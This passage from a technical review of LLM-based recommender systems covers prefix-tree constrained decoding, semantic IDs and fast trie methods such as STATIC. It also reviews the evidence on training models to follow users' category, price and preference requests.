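| Item similarity | Items with many users in common stay close together | 0.5 × (1 + rank correlation) |
| User fit | The item the user chose next ranks high, given the rewritten history | exp(−(rank − 1)/2000) |
| Easy decoding | The title has low perplexity, meaning a language model can predict it easily | exp(−α × perplexity) |
| Brevity | The new title is shorter than the old one | 1/(1 + (new length/old length)²) |
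| Distinctness | A language model can pick the original title out of four similar ones | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |

A title half as long as the original, for example, earns a brevity reward of 0.8, while one of equal length earns 0.5.

With all five rewards, rewriting raised the hit ratio from 0.080 to 0.087 on Steam, with smaller gains on the other datasets. On Toys, the version with three rewards did better. Liao and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of weights, but in their own test on Steam, different weights gave hit ratios from 0.078 to 0.093, a range about twice as large as the gain from rewriting.

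A more serious problem is that no reward checks whether the new title is accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriter turned "Batman: Bad Blood" into "Batman: Dark Knight Down". The path in the tree leads to a real film, so the recommendation counts as valid, but a customer who searches for the new title will not find the film. A service can avoid this by using the rewritten title internally and displaying the original.

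### Building semantic IDs by residual quantisation

RecLM-token, the remaining version, writes a semantic ID between the markers. To create the codes, it first turns the item's text into a vector *z*. It then approximates the vector in stages, each with its own codebook, a learned list of numbered vectors. At stage *d*, the system picks the codebook vector $c_d$ nearest to what is left of *z*, and subtracts it:

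$$r_1 = z, \qquad r_{d+1} = r_d - c_d$$

The numbers of the chosen vectors form the code. Suppose an item's vector is (5.2, 1.1). The first codebook contains (5, 0) as number 1 and (0, 5) as number 2, so the first token is 1 and the remainder is (0.2, 1.1). The second codebook contains (1, 0) as number 1 and (0, 1) as number 2. Number 2 is nearest to the remainder, so the code is (1, 2). An item at (5.9, 0.2) gets the code (1, 1). The two items share their first token because they are close together, and the second token distinguishes them.

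Training adjusts the codebooks so that the sum of the chosen vectors closely approximates *z* and a decoder network can reconstruct the original text vector from that sum. After the recommender learns to write the codes, reinforcement learning gives a generated list 1 point if it contains the item the user chose next, plus the NDCG credit for that item's position.

Very similar items can get the same code. The usual solution is to reserve the last token for telling them apart, as *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026) does. Without that token, a valid code may refer to several items, and the system needs another rule to choose between them. *SIDScope* (2026), a set of diagnostic tests for semantic IDs, therefore records both whether each code is valid and how many items it refers to.

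*SIDScope* also measured what a constraint adds when a model has learned its codes well, and found a far smaller effect than for toy titles. A trained TIGER model produced 50 codes for each of 500 test cases on tool purchases. Without a constraint, 988 of the 25,000 codes (4%) matched no item. Adding one eliminated these invalid codes and raised the number of cases in which the wanted item appeared among the 50 codes from 35 to 39. The wanted item was in the top 20 in 4.2% of cases with or without the constraint.

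### How the remedies compare

The table shows HR@10 for RecLM and several alternatives from Liao and colleagues' main comparison. LC-Rec is an earlier semantic-ID system, built here on the same Llama model.

| System | Steam | Movies | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0694 | 0.1510 | 0.0589 |
| BIGRec (nearest item to the text) | 0.0396 | 0.0861 | 0.0405 |
| Llama 3, prompted to use the marker | 0.0261 | 0.0246 | 0.0354 |
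| LC-Rec (semantic IDs) | 0.0725 | 0.1607 | 0.0790 |
| RecLM-ret (nearest item to the vector) | 0.0600 | 0.1145 | 0.0596 |
| RecLM-cgen (titles) | 0.0868 | 0.1467 | 0.0657 |
| RecLM-token (semantic IDs) | 0.0733 | 0.1700 | 0.0714 |

All three RecLM versions, BIGRec and LC-Rec reduced the out-of-catalogue rate to zero, so this rate can't be used to choose between them. Titles worked best on Steam, while semantic IDs worked best on the two Amazon datasets. On Toys, LC-Rec had a higher hit ratio than any version of RecLM, but RecLM-token ranked the correct items higher (an NDCG@10 of 0.065, compared with 0.058 for LC-Rec).

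The prompted Llama model is the only system in the table that recommended out-of-catalogue items, in 2.6% of places on Steam, 11.9% on Movies and 4.2% on Toys. It used the same prefix tree as RecLM-cgen but had no fine-tuning, only an instruction to write the start marker before each item. The tree constrains the output only after that marker, so if the model omits it, the title is generated without constraint and may not be in the catalogue.

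Liao and colleagues tested conversations in which a request for ten items came between two maths questions, and counted the markers in each answer. In response to the request, the prompted model wrote exactly ten markers in 72% of cases on Steam, 70% on Movies and 40% on Toys. RecLM-cgen and RecLM-token wrote exactly ten every time, and almost never wrote a marker in answer to a maths question. Fine-tuning made the use of markers reliable, but text outside them remains unconstrained, so a sentence that compares a recommended toy to another product can still name one that doesn't exist.

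Fine-tuning a model for recommendations can damage its other abilities. The next table gives the accuracy on four general tests after training on toys.

| Test | Llama 3, no fine-tuning | BIGRec | RecLM-ret | RecLM-cgen | RecLM-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.5% | 62.2% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 64.0% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 66.1% | 34.0% | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 78.6% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 75.6% |
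| Programming (HumanEval) | 64.0% | 44.5% | 56.1% | 59.8% | 51.2% |

RecLM-cgen's scores fell the least overall, perhaps because it represents items as ordinary words. RecLM-ret's maths score fell by more than half, but it could probably still do arithmetic, since it answered 64% of the maths questions correctly in the conversation test. The format of the standalone test may explain part of the drop.

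### How a constraint can change the ranking

There are two ways to apply a prefix tree, and they can rank the same items differently. Both set the probability of invalid tokens to zero, but only one then rescales the probabilities of the valid tokens so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives "Copper" a probability of 60% and "Moss" 40%. After "Copper", it gives "Tide" 24%, "Lantern" 9% and the invalid "Kingdom" 67%. After "Moss", it gives "Parade" 90%.

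| Game | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| *Copper Tide* | 0.60 × 0.24 = 0.14 | 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.44 |
| *Copper Lantern* | 0.60 × 0.09 = 0.05 | 0.60 × 0.27 = 0.16 |
| *Moss Parade* | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 |

Before rescaling, the model assigns *Moss Parade* more than twice the probability of *Copper Tide*. Rescaling reverses their order because it redistributes the probability of *Copper Kingdom* to *Copper Tide* and *Copper Lantern*. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of unintended bias as a general problem of decoding with prefix trees.

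The right method depends on how the model was trained. A model trained with the ordinary loss learned probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so not rescaling them during decoding preserves its ranking. The masked softmax loss and RecLM's scope mask train the model on rescaled probabilities, so decoding should rescale them too.

### Making prefix trees fast

Checking each token against a tree added modest overhead for RecLM. Constrained decoding reduced generation speed by 5% to 8% in one test, and Liao and colleagues reported that producing ten recommendations took 1.22 times as long in total as with free decoding. Increasing the catalogue from 10,000 items to a million added only eight seconds to a run of more than eight minutes. The tree for about 50,000 items took half a gigabyte of memory, and adding 10,000 new items took four minutes, including rewriting their titles.

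Large services have much less time to spare. Google's engineers wanted each decoding step on YouTube to take no more than 10 milliseconds. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026) explain why an ordinary tree is slow on accelerators, the specialised chips (GPUs and Google's TPUs) that run language models. Following a tree means jumping between memory addresses, while accelerators work fastest when they read long continuous blocks. Many accelerator programs also need a fixed sequence of operations, but the number of branches differs from node to node. Keeping the tree on the computer's ordinary processor (CPU) instead makes the accelerator wait at every step for the list of valid tokens.

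Their method, STATIC, turns the tree into a table before decoding begins. Each row stands for a node, each column for a token, and a cell contains the node that the token leads to. For the three games, this gives:

| Node | Copper | Lantern | Moss | Parade | Tide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | – | 2 | – | – |
| 1 (Copper) | – | 3 | – | – | 4 |
| 2 (Moss) | – | – | – | 5 | – |

Most cells are empty, and in a real catalogue nearly all of them are. STATIC therefore stores the table as a sparse matrix, which keeps only the filled cells, in three plain lists:

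- tokens: Copper, Moss, Lantern, Tide, Parade
- next nodes: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- where each node's entries begin: 0, 2, 4, 5

To find the valid tokens after "Copper", the system looks up node 1. Node 1's entries are stored together starting at position 2, and node 2's start at position 4, so the system reads positions 2 and 3 and gets "Lantern" and "Tide". STATIC always reads as many entries as the largest node at that level has and discards the surplus, so that the operations are identical for every node. For the first two tokens, where most combinations exist, it uses a full table instead of a sparse one.

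Su and colleagues measured the added time per decoding step with a 3-billion-parameter model and a set of 20 million YouTube videos.

| Method | Added time | Relative to the model's own time |
|---|---|---|
| STATIC | 0.033 ms | 0.25% |
| Binary search, 50 most likely tokens only | 1.56 ms | 11.9% |
| Hashed table of prefixes | 12.3 ms | 94% |
| Tree on the CPU | 31.3 ms | 239% |
| Binary search, all tokens | 34.1 ms | 260% |

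STATIC was 948 times faster than the tree on the CPU and 47 to 1,033 times faster than the two forms of binary search, a method from Ye and colleagues. The faster binary search can miss valid tokens outside the top 50, and the hashed table accepts some invalid ones, so neither gives the same guarantee as STATIC. STATIC needs about 90 megabytes of memory per million items, or at most 1.8 gigabytes for the full set.

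### Using the tree to enforce business rules

A service can build the tree from only the catalogue items that are in stock, available in a region, or recently uploaded. Filtering the finished list is simpler, but the model may then use all its computation on items that the filter removes.

Google used STATIC to add a source of videos from the last seven days to the home feed of a short-video product. Every video from this source met the seven-day limit. In a live A/B test, views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1%, clicks per recommendation by 0.15%, and satisfaction in one group of users by 0.15%. The test shows that adding the source was worthwhile, but it cannot show that users benefited from the constraint itself, because it didn't compare constrained decoding with another way of finding recent videos.

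A restricted tree can also help with new items, which generative models rarely recommend because the items were absent from their training data. Su and colleagues removed the newest 2% of Amazon products from the training data and tested the model on users whose next item was one of them. The model never ranked the right item first when it could generate any item in the catalogue. With a tree of only new items, it ranked the right one first in 4.4% of cases for toys, 4.3% for beauty products and 1.2% for sports goods. The restriction made the task easier because every correct answer was a new item, but random guesses from the same set were right in less than 0.5% of cases.

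### Training models to stay within the catalogue

Some researchers try to make the model reliable enough to do without a hard constraint. A term ID describes an item with a few standard keywords. *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of the "Retrospec Bicycles Urban/Fixed Gear Saddle", whose term ID is "Cycling", "Bicycle-part", "Saddle", "Fixed-gear". Like semantic IDs, term IDs are short, and similar items get similar ones, but term IDs consist of words the language model already knows.

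Zhang, She and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Native Recommendation Potential*, use five keywords per item in a system called GRLM. A language model writes the keywords after seeing the descriptions of similar items, so that it doesn't label one phone "Cell-Phone" and the next "Mobile-Phone", and so that it includes details that set the item apart. The recommender then learns both to produce these keywords from an item's description and to predict the keywords of a user's next item. If the result matches no item exactly, the system picks the item with the highest score

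$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{j+1} \, [\text{keyword } j \text{ matches}]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Early keywords count more. An item that shares only the first two scores 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.83, while one that shares only the last three scores 0.62.

Without any constraint on decoding, GRLM generated keyword sequences that belonged to real items 98.9% to 99.8% of the time, a far higher rate than for free titles. Even so, at an error rate of 1.1%, about one in ten ten-item lists would contain at least one invalid sequence if errors are independent. GRLM's matching step replaces invalid sequences with real items, but the substitute may be a poor one, as in BIGRec.

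GRLM also recommended well, placing the wanted toy in its top ten in 9.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% for the best alternative and 6.3% for SASRec. The figure fell to 8.6% without the similar items as context for the keywords. Zhang and colleagues did not compare GRLM with a version that uses a prefix tree, so it is unknown whether the freedom to write other keywords helps.

Logit space constrained fine-tuning (LCFT) sounds like another remedy, and Ravikumar lists it as one, but it addresses a different problem. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Space Constrained Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, work with models that answer yes or no about an item the prompt already names. By "hallucination" they mean giving the same answer to opposite questions, such as answering "No" both when asked whether a user will like a film and when asked whether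 the user will dislike it. LCFT adds a term to the ordinary loss that drives the two answers apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LCFT} = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \, D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{like}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x_{dislike})\big)$$

The KL divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the weight of the new term. LCFT raised AUC, the probability that an item the user liked scores above one the user didn't, from 0.730 to 0.745 on films and from 0.811 to 0.822 on books. Deng and colleagues report no out-of-catalogue rate, and their setup did not allow the models to name items. They also warn that pushing the answers apart may make a model overconfident. Consistent answers can still be wrong, for instance if the model predicts that a user will dislike a film the user would enjoy.

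### What a prefix tree does not ensure

A tree guarantees that each finished path belongs to an item in the tree. It doesn't determine how many items the model recommends, as the prompted Llama model's varying number of markers shows. It also doesn't prevent repeats without an addition such as RecLM-cgen's counter. RecLM-token repeated about 1% of its items on Movies and Toys, even though all of them were valid. *Omni-SID* (2026) recommends separate counts for invalid codes, duplicates and items the user already has, because a combined rate would hide which problem a system has. It also treats missing recommendations as misses, so a system cannot improve its score by returning a shorter list.

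Other rules change too often to encode in a tree built in advance. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search system that Uber Eats is developing, in which one model generates a page of 20 restaurants and shops with five products under each. Every store must deliver to the customer's address, no chain may appear twice, and every product must be on the menu of the store above it. The set of valid tokens therefore depends on the customer and on everything already on the page.

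One solution is to number the items in the order of the tree, so that the items below any node form an unbroken range. With *Copper Tide* as 0, *Copper Lantern* as 1 and *Moss Parade* as 2, "Copper" covers the range from 0 to 1. If a customer can get only games 1 and 2, and *Copper Lantern* is already on the page, the range for "Copper" contains one available game and one blocked game. Subtracting the blocked count from the available count leaves zero, so "Copper" is not a valid token. "Moss" has one available game and none blocked, so it is valid. These counts take only a few quick searches in sorted lists, and the system never starts a code that it cannot finish.

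This flexibility slows generation. A direct version on the GPU took about five times as long per token as free decoding, and the fastest of 36 versions took about 1.7 times as long. The fastest version follows the tree on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so it spends less time waiting than the CPU method that Su and colleagues tested. The slowdown is hard to avoid in Uber's case, where only about one in ten billion possible codes belongs to a real store or product. When Fang and colleagues removed the tree and its lists, the model still filled all 20 places with few repeats, but none of the stores existed.

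None of these additions alone makes the system follow a request. If a customer asks for a relaxing game under 20 dollars, the service can build the tree from games under 20 dollars, but only after another component has turned the price limit into a filter. "Relaxing" is harder to filter for, because a catalogue may have no such label. Without a filter, every game in stock is a valid path, including a stressful one that costs 60 dollars.

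## Making the model follow what the user asks for

A prefix tree restricts a model to recommending real games, but when a customer asks for a relaxing game under 20 dollars, the model must also follow that request. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to teach this because its examples contain no requests.

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Controllable Recommendations*, Lu, Lian and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on users' requests as well as their histories. They started with worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. To their knowledge, no one had combined the two for controllable recommendation before.

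### Three kinds of request

Lu and colleagues sort requests by what a system has to check. An implicit request gives the model only the user's history, from which it has to work out what would suit them. A request about each item, such as "no shooters", sets a condition that every recommended game must meet. A request about the whole list, such as "at most 20% action", depends on the other games in the list, so the system can't check it one game at a time. In a list of ten, a third action game would break the limit, however well it suits the user.

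A model that writes its list from beginning to end only has to recognise a shooter to obey "no shooters", but to keep action games to at most 20% of the list, it also has to account for the list's length and the number of action games already in it. A prefix tree built without shooters would enforce "no shooters", but an ordinary prefix tree cannot enforce the 20% limit because it does not count the games in each category.

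### Examples of lists that obey

The worked examples included requests for ordinary recommendations, for more of a category, for as little of it as possible, and for a category to fill less than, about or more than a given percentage of the list. In a search task, the model had to list any items from a category, which taught it which titles belong to that category. Lu and colleagues took half of the training data from ShareGPT, a collection of general chatbot conversations, to preserve the model's other abilities.

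Lu and colleagues built complete lists by adding SASRec's predictions after the user's real next item, a method that Liao and colleagues later used. If the request concerned a category, they filtered the predictions so that the list met the request. For "at most 20% action" in a list of ten, the list contained no more than two action games and otherwise followed SASRec's ranking.

All of these answers are correct, so the model cannot learn from them that five action games are worse than three.

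### Rewards for items and for lists

The second stage supplies that information. The model writes two lists for each request, and a set of rules scores them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then uses the scores to update the model. As in ReRe, a penalty discourages large departures from the starting model.

The model receives a reward each time it completes the title of a recommended item. Half of the reward reflects the user's taste, and the other half depends on whether the item fits the request. The taste part is 1 for the item the user chose next and −1 for an item that does not exist, repeats an earlier one, is already in the user's history or exceeds the requested number. Other items get a taste score based on their rank in SASRec's predictions.

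The complete list earns a further reward, which again combines taste and obedience. For a request that a category should fill at most a share *m* of a list of *k* items, the obedience part is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2\big(\max(n - km,\, 0) + 2\big)}$$

where *n* is the number of items from that category. With ten items and a 20% cap, *km* is 2. A list with four items from the category exceeds the cap by two and earns 1/log₂ 4, or 0.5. A list with two items earns 1/log₂ 2, which is 1.

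| Items from the category | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The first item over the limit lowers the reward the most. Each further item lowers it less, and a list made up entirely of the restricted category still earns 0.30. The formula therefore rewards fixing a list that is just over the limit much more than improving one that is far over it. Lu and colleagues multiplied the list reward by ten so that the rewards for single items would not outweigh it.

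### How often the model obeyed

Lu and colleagues tested the model on Amazon films and television programmes (Movie) and on Steam games. The table shows the Movie results at each stage of training. The "no request" column gives the final model's results when the prompt did not mention the category.

| Request and measure | No request | Trained on recommendations only | All worked examples | With list rewards | With list and item rewards |
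|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of a category: its share of the list | 7.8% | 8.7% | 81.4% | 89.1% | 93.5% |
| Avoid a category: its share of the list | 38.4% | 36.0% | 19.4% | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| At most 20%: lists that comply | 16.3% | 31.0% | 29.2% | 33.7% | 45.9% |
| About 30%: lists within one item | 4.7% | 16.1% | 58.7% | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| At least 30%: lists that comply | 9.2% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 48.2% | 62.0% |
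| This category but not that one: share of items that fit both | 7.9% | 8.2% | 34.6% | 44.2% | 49.6% |

A model trained only on recommendations largely ignored requests for more of a category. The worked examples produced most of the improvement on these requests, but all of the improvement in keeping to the 20% cap came from the rewards. The final model still exceeded the cap in more than half of its lists. The training data contained no requests of the form "this but not that", and about half of the items recommended for such requests satisfied both conditions.

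Results were better on Steam, where the requested category rose from 29.9% to 95.8% of the list, the unwanted category fell from 54.0% to 5.5%, and 70.6% of lists stayed within the 20% cap.

The model seems to have more trouble with quantities than with categories. When asked for more of a category, it filled 93.5% of the list with it on average. Lists like that would nearly always satisfy a request for "at least 30%", yet the model satisfied that request in only 62% of cases. The compliance figures need some caution, however, because two results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning are hard to reconcile with the published formula. When asked to avoid a Movie category, GPT-3.5 gave it only 7.8% of the places, but reportedly kept to the 20% cap in just 1.8% of lists. The compliance measure may include a condition that the formula leaves out.

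GPT-3.5's 7.8% is also better than the trained model's 11.5%, but this is because it recommends invented films. In a separate test, about two-thirds of the titles it recommended were not in the Movie catalogue. An invented film belongs to no category, so the measure counts it as avoiding the unwanted one, and scores for following instructions therefore mean little unless the recommended items are real.

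The hit ratios in these tests can also mislead. The final model's HR@10 on Movie rose from 0.115 to 0.234 when the prompt asked for more items from a category. But Lu and colleagues always requested the hidden item's category, so the prompt contained a strong clue to the answer.

### Formatting errors and side effects

Lu and colleagues tested formatting by asking for lists of 11 to 15 items, longer than any in training, and the model always wrote the right number. On the Movie dataset, reinforcement learning reduced repeated items from 9.6% to 1.1%, non-existent items from 5.3% to 1.0%, and items already in the user's history from 4.0% to 1.2%. Constrained decoding could have removed the non-existent items without any training.

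The rewards slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary recommendations. HR@10 on Movie fell from 0.121 after the worked examples to 0.115 after reinforcement learning. SASRec scored 0.123. On Steam, HR@10 fell from 0.104 to 0.100.

Arithmetic declined more. The original Llama 2 solved 28.6% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test. The model solved 18.4% after training on the worked examples and 17.8% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the loss came from the first stage. General knowledge (MMLU) did not decline. The version trained only on recommendations, without the ShareGPT conversations, fell to 13.2% in maths and from 44.0% to 34.1% in general knowledge, which suggests that the conversations helped preserve both abilities.

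### Price bands, brands and hard filters

*Token-Controlled Re-ranking for Sequential Recommendation via LLMs* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces COREC, which offers finer control than a category name. A shopper can set a brand, a price range, and a range for the product's Amazon rank. SASRec selects a small set of candidates, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 then reorders them instead of writing item names.

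The settings enter the prompt as control tokens, new vocabulary entries that mark an attribute and its value, such as a price of 0 to 10 dollars or the brand Disney. The same tokens replace the price and brand in the descriptions of past purchases and candidates, so the model can match a request to a product directly. In a comparison, defining the tokens in the prompt without fine-tuning worked much worse, so the model needs fine-tuning to learn what they mean.

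For training, each candidate gets one point for every constraint it meets and one more if it is the item the user bought next. The loss compares all pairs of candidates with different numbers of points. If candidate *i* has more points than candidate *j*, and the model gives them the scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the pair contributes

$$-\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

which is small when the model ranks *i* well above *j*.

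Dai and colleagues use two measures of how well a model follows a user's constraints. Control precision is the share of the top three items that meet every constraint, and control depth is the position of the first item that does. The table shows control precision on two Amazon datasets, with the best result from six other recommenders in brackets.

| Constraints | Home products | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
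| Price | 58.3% (50.0%) | 71.6% (54.3%) |
| Price and rank | 21.6% (11.5%) | 32.0% (23.8%) |
| Price, rank and brand | 8.5% (5.3%) | 9.2% (6.3%) |

COREC ranks first in every comparison, but with three constraints, more than 90% of its top items miss at least one. Much of this fall in precision comes from a shortage of matching candidates rather than a failure to follow the constraints. Dai and colleagues drew the constraints from the attributes of six candidates, and few candidates, if any, matched all three. If only one matches, even a perfect ranking has a precision of just 33%.

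The measure may also slightly overstate compliance. An item counts as compliant when its points reach the number of constraints. If those points include the bonus for the item the user bought, as they do in training, that item can miss one constraint and still count as compliant.

A simple alternative is a hard filter, which removes every candidate that fails a constraint. It achieves the highest possible control precision, but Dai and colleagues found that its NDCG declined as they added constraints, because few candidates remained. COREC's NDCG held up better, though the comparison favours COREC in that it used a language model much larger than SASRec, which ordered the filter's remaining items.

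Whether a filter or COREC's flexible ranking works better depends on the request. A filter suits price limits, because someone with a budget of 20 dollars gains nothing from a well-ranked game that costs 30. The filter should run over the whole catalogue, where it is much less likely to leave an empty list than among six candidates. Flexible ranking makes more sense when a shopper mentions a favourite brand, since they may be glad to see a close alternative.

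### Preferences written as text

Users want many things that don't correspond to a setting. *Preference Discerning with LLM-Enhanced Generative Retrieval* (Paischer, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, Mender, that lets users state a preference in a sentence, such as wanting comfortable augmented-reality devices that don't strain the eyes. Mender places this sentence before a text description of the user's history. A small pretrained language model encodes both, and a decoder generates the semantic ID of the recommended item.

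Public datasets contain few stated preferences, so Paischer and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 infer five preferences for each user from earlier reviews and purchases. Human judges found about 75% of them correct. For each training example, the researchers chose the preference most similar to the user's next item.

The steering tests change the sentence and the item that counts as correct. In the easier version, the correct item closely resembles the one the user chose. In the harder version, the history stays the same, but the correct item is the one in the catalogue least like the user's choice. Another test pairs one item with two opposite sentences, and the model passes only if it recommends the item for "likes" and leaves it out for "does not like". The table shows how often the main version of Mender succeeded with ten recommendations.

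| Test | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendation with a preference | 9.4% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Steering to a similar item | 8.4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Steering to a very different item | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Likes and dislikes | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Mender improved ordinary recommendations considerably. TIGER, which receives no preferences, succeeded 6.0% of the time on toys. Part of Mender's lead may come from how the preference sentence was chosen, because picking the one closest to the hidden item reveals some information about that item. Mender and the other models generally did worse when given all five sentences instead.

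Steering worked over short distances but barely worked over long ones. The result for dislikes is harder to interpret, because a model also fails that test if it cannot find the item for the positive sentence. Success rates on ordinary recommendations were below 10%, so many failures probably have that cause.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CCBR, that gives the user an entire profile to edit. Multimodal models describe each item in words from photographs of clothes, film trailers or recordings of songs, without seeing the item's title. A language model then condenses the descriptions of a user's items into a profile. A text encoder turns the profile into a vector, which CCBR aligns with the user vectors of a conventional recommender, and that recommender scores the catalogue. A user who is tired of horror films can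 delete the reference to them from the profile, and the scores change accordingly.

Öncel and colleagues measured how well a recommender follows a user's request by how much an edit to the user's profile changes the recommendations. If 4 of the top 20 films are comedies before the user adds "comedy" to the profile and 9 are afterwards, the effect is +0.25. They had a language model add or remove one attribute at a time and averaged the effects over users. Unlike a simple count, this measure excludes comedies that the system would have recommended anyway.

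Removing a film genre from the profile clearly reduced that genre's share of the recommendations. Adding one worked well for some genres and less well for others. Drama's share was hard to raise or lower, probably because half of the films are labelled as dramas. The edits had a stronger effect than in TEARS, an earlier system with editable text profiles.

In Öncel and colleagues' tests, NDCG@100 was between 3% and 32% lower with CCBR than with the conventional recommender on which each version was built, although they write that CCBR does not significantly reduce recommendation quality. The losses were smallest on films and clothes and largest on music, where NDCG@100 dropped from 0.462 to 0.313, evidently because a short text cannot hold everything that a listening history reveals about a person's taste.

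### Teaching a model what "not" means

Both systems handled dislikes poorly until their training data included examples of them. Ordinary interaction records show what people chose, so profiles based on them list only likes. A model that has seen "horror" only in the profiles of people who like it may still recommend horror films when a profile includes "dislikes horror".

Öncel and colleagues tested this on films, where low ratings reveal dislikes. They changed genre likes in the profiles to dislikes, such as "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror". A model trained on purely positive profiles did not respond consistently, but one trained on profiles with both likes (from ratings of four or five stars) and dislikes (from ratings of one or two) recommended a smaller share of films from the disliked genre.

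Paischer and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Mender. They added examples that train the model to give disliked items a lower probability, but weighted these less because they otherwise dominated the loss. Mender learned to tell likes from dislikes only when trained on positive and negative examples together. Adding examples of distant steering also improved that ability, and a version trained on all the data did better on every type of steering without losing accuracy on ordinary recommendations. Mender's poor results in the table therefore reflect its training data more than a limit of the method.

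### Turning a request into a score

A request can also steer a conventional recommender. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type anything from "movies with a green ogre" to a standing instruction never to show war films. A conventional system already adds up several signals, such as the predicted chance that the user will like or share an item. CTRL-Rec adds one more:

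$$\text{score}(u, i, r) = \text{score}_{base}(u, i) + w\,v(u, i, r)$$

Here *v* estimates how satisfied user *u* would be with item *i* given the request *r*, and *w* is the weight of the request. Asking a large language model for this estimate would take one call per item, which is impractical for a catalogue of millions. Carroll and colleagues therefore collected 220,000 judgements from a large model on simulated requests and trained two smaller models to reproduce them:

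$$v(u, i, r) \approx f(u, r) \cdot g(i)$$

The system computes the item vectors *g(i)* in advance, so a new request needs only one run of *f* and a set of quick multiplications. The request can therefore influence which items the system considers, not just the order of a short list.

In the first test, Carroll and colleagues measured how far requests could move a list of recommendations. They picked two random MovieLens users and tried to turn the first user's list into the second's. They began with the best combination of genre and decade filters, then let a language model write up to three successive requests. The requests closed 30% to 45% of the remaining distance. This figure is optimistic for real users, because the language model could see the target list and real users usually don't know in advance which films they want.

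In the second test, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight with filters and typed requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. The share of recommended films they had already watched was 5% with requests, down from 15% without. They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

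These results show that people liked being able to type a request. They are weaker evidence that CTRL-Rec followed those requests, because Carroll and colleagues measured users' sense of control, not the share of films that fitted each request. The participants were also film enthusiasts who knew which version they were using. CTRL-Rec scores each film separately, so it cannot handle requests about the whole list, such as half comedies and half thrillers.

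### Steering during decoding

A service's operator may also want control, for instance to make lists more varied during a sale. Retraining the model for each change is slow. *Controllable Generative Recommendation via Guided Token Refinement* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents ReGen, a system that adjusts the model's logits while it generates semantic IDs. ReGen acts on the early tokens, which set the general type of item.

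For variety, ReGen lowers the logits of early tokens that are common in the user's history. If token *v* has appeared $n_v$ times at that position, its logit *z* becomes

$$z' = z - \lambda \log(1 + n_v)$$

where λ sets the strength of the control. This divides the token's weight in the softmax by $(1 + n_v)^{\lambda}$. With λ = 4, one earlier appearance divides the weight by 16 and three appearances divide it by 256.

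Such strong pressure could produce codes whose beginnings and endings don't belong together. ReGen therefore predicts all four tokens at once instead of from left to right. It keeps those with high probabilities and predicts the others again over several rounds, while a prefix tree rules out codes that belong to no item. A final step selects ten items, favoring categories that are not yet in the list.

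Zhang and colleagues measured control by the number of different categories in the list. On musical instrument data, they raised this diversity score from 0.41 to 0.59, while the share of lists containing the hidden item fell by 8%. For TIGER with a reranking step that favours variety, that share fell by 26% for the same increase in diversity.

A high diversity score does not guarantee relevant recommendations. When the researchers switched off the repeated predictions, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.73, but the share of lists with the hidden item fell from 3.4% to 1.3%. They call this "illusory diversity" because the items were varied only in that they had little to do with the user. Without the prefix tree, only 28% of the codes on this dataset belonged to real items.

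ReGen has so far controlled only variety. It does not take typed requests as input, and applying it to a request like "no shooters" would require a rule that links shooters to particular tokens.

An operator can also choose which behaviour recommendations should encourage. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) describes a generative recommender that is instructed to aim for clicks, additions to the shopping cart or orders. Its developers tested whether the instruction changed the output by using the same one for every test case. With the instruction for orders, the system found 53.0% of the items people ordered, the same as with the correct instruction for each case, but the share of clicked items it found fell from 43.0% to 34.5% (both in lists of 512). The instruction redirected the recommendations, but towards the operator's aim rather than a wish the user had expressed.

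### Ambiguous requests and sensitivity to wording

Typed requests are easier to write than settings but harder to interpret. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and describes four connected problems with control through language. A request may have several meanings. Small changes in wording may change the recommended items or their order. When the result is wrong, neither users nor developers can easily tell whether the model misread the request, misjudged the user's taste or ranked the items badly. Exact instructions also take many words. A setting such as "diversity=0.8" becomes a long sentence about wanting more variety without too much repetition, and that sentence is still open to interpretation.

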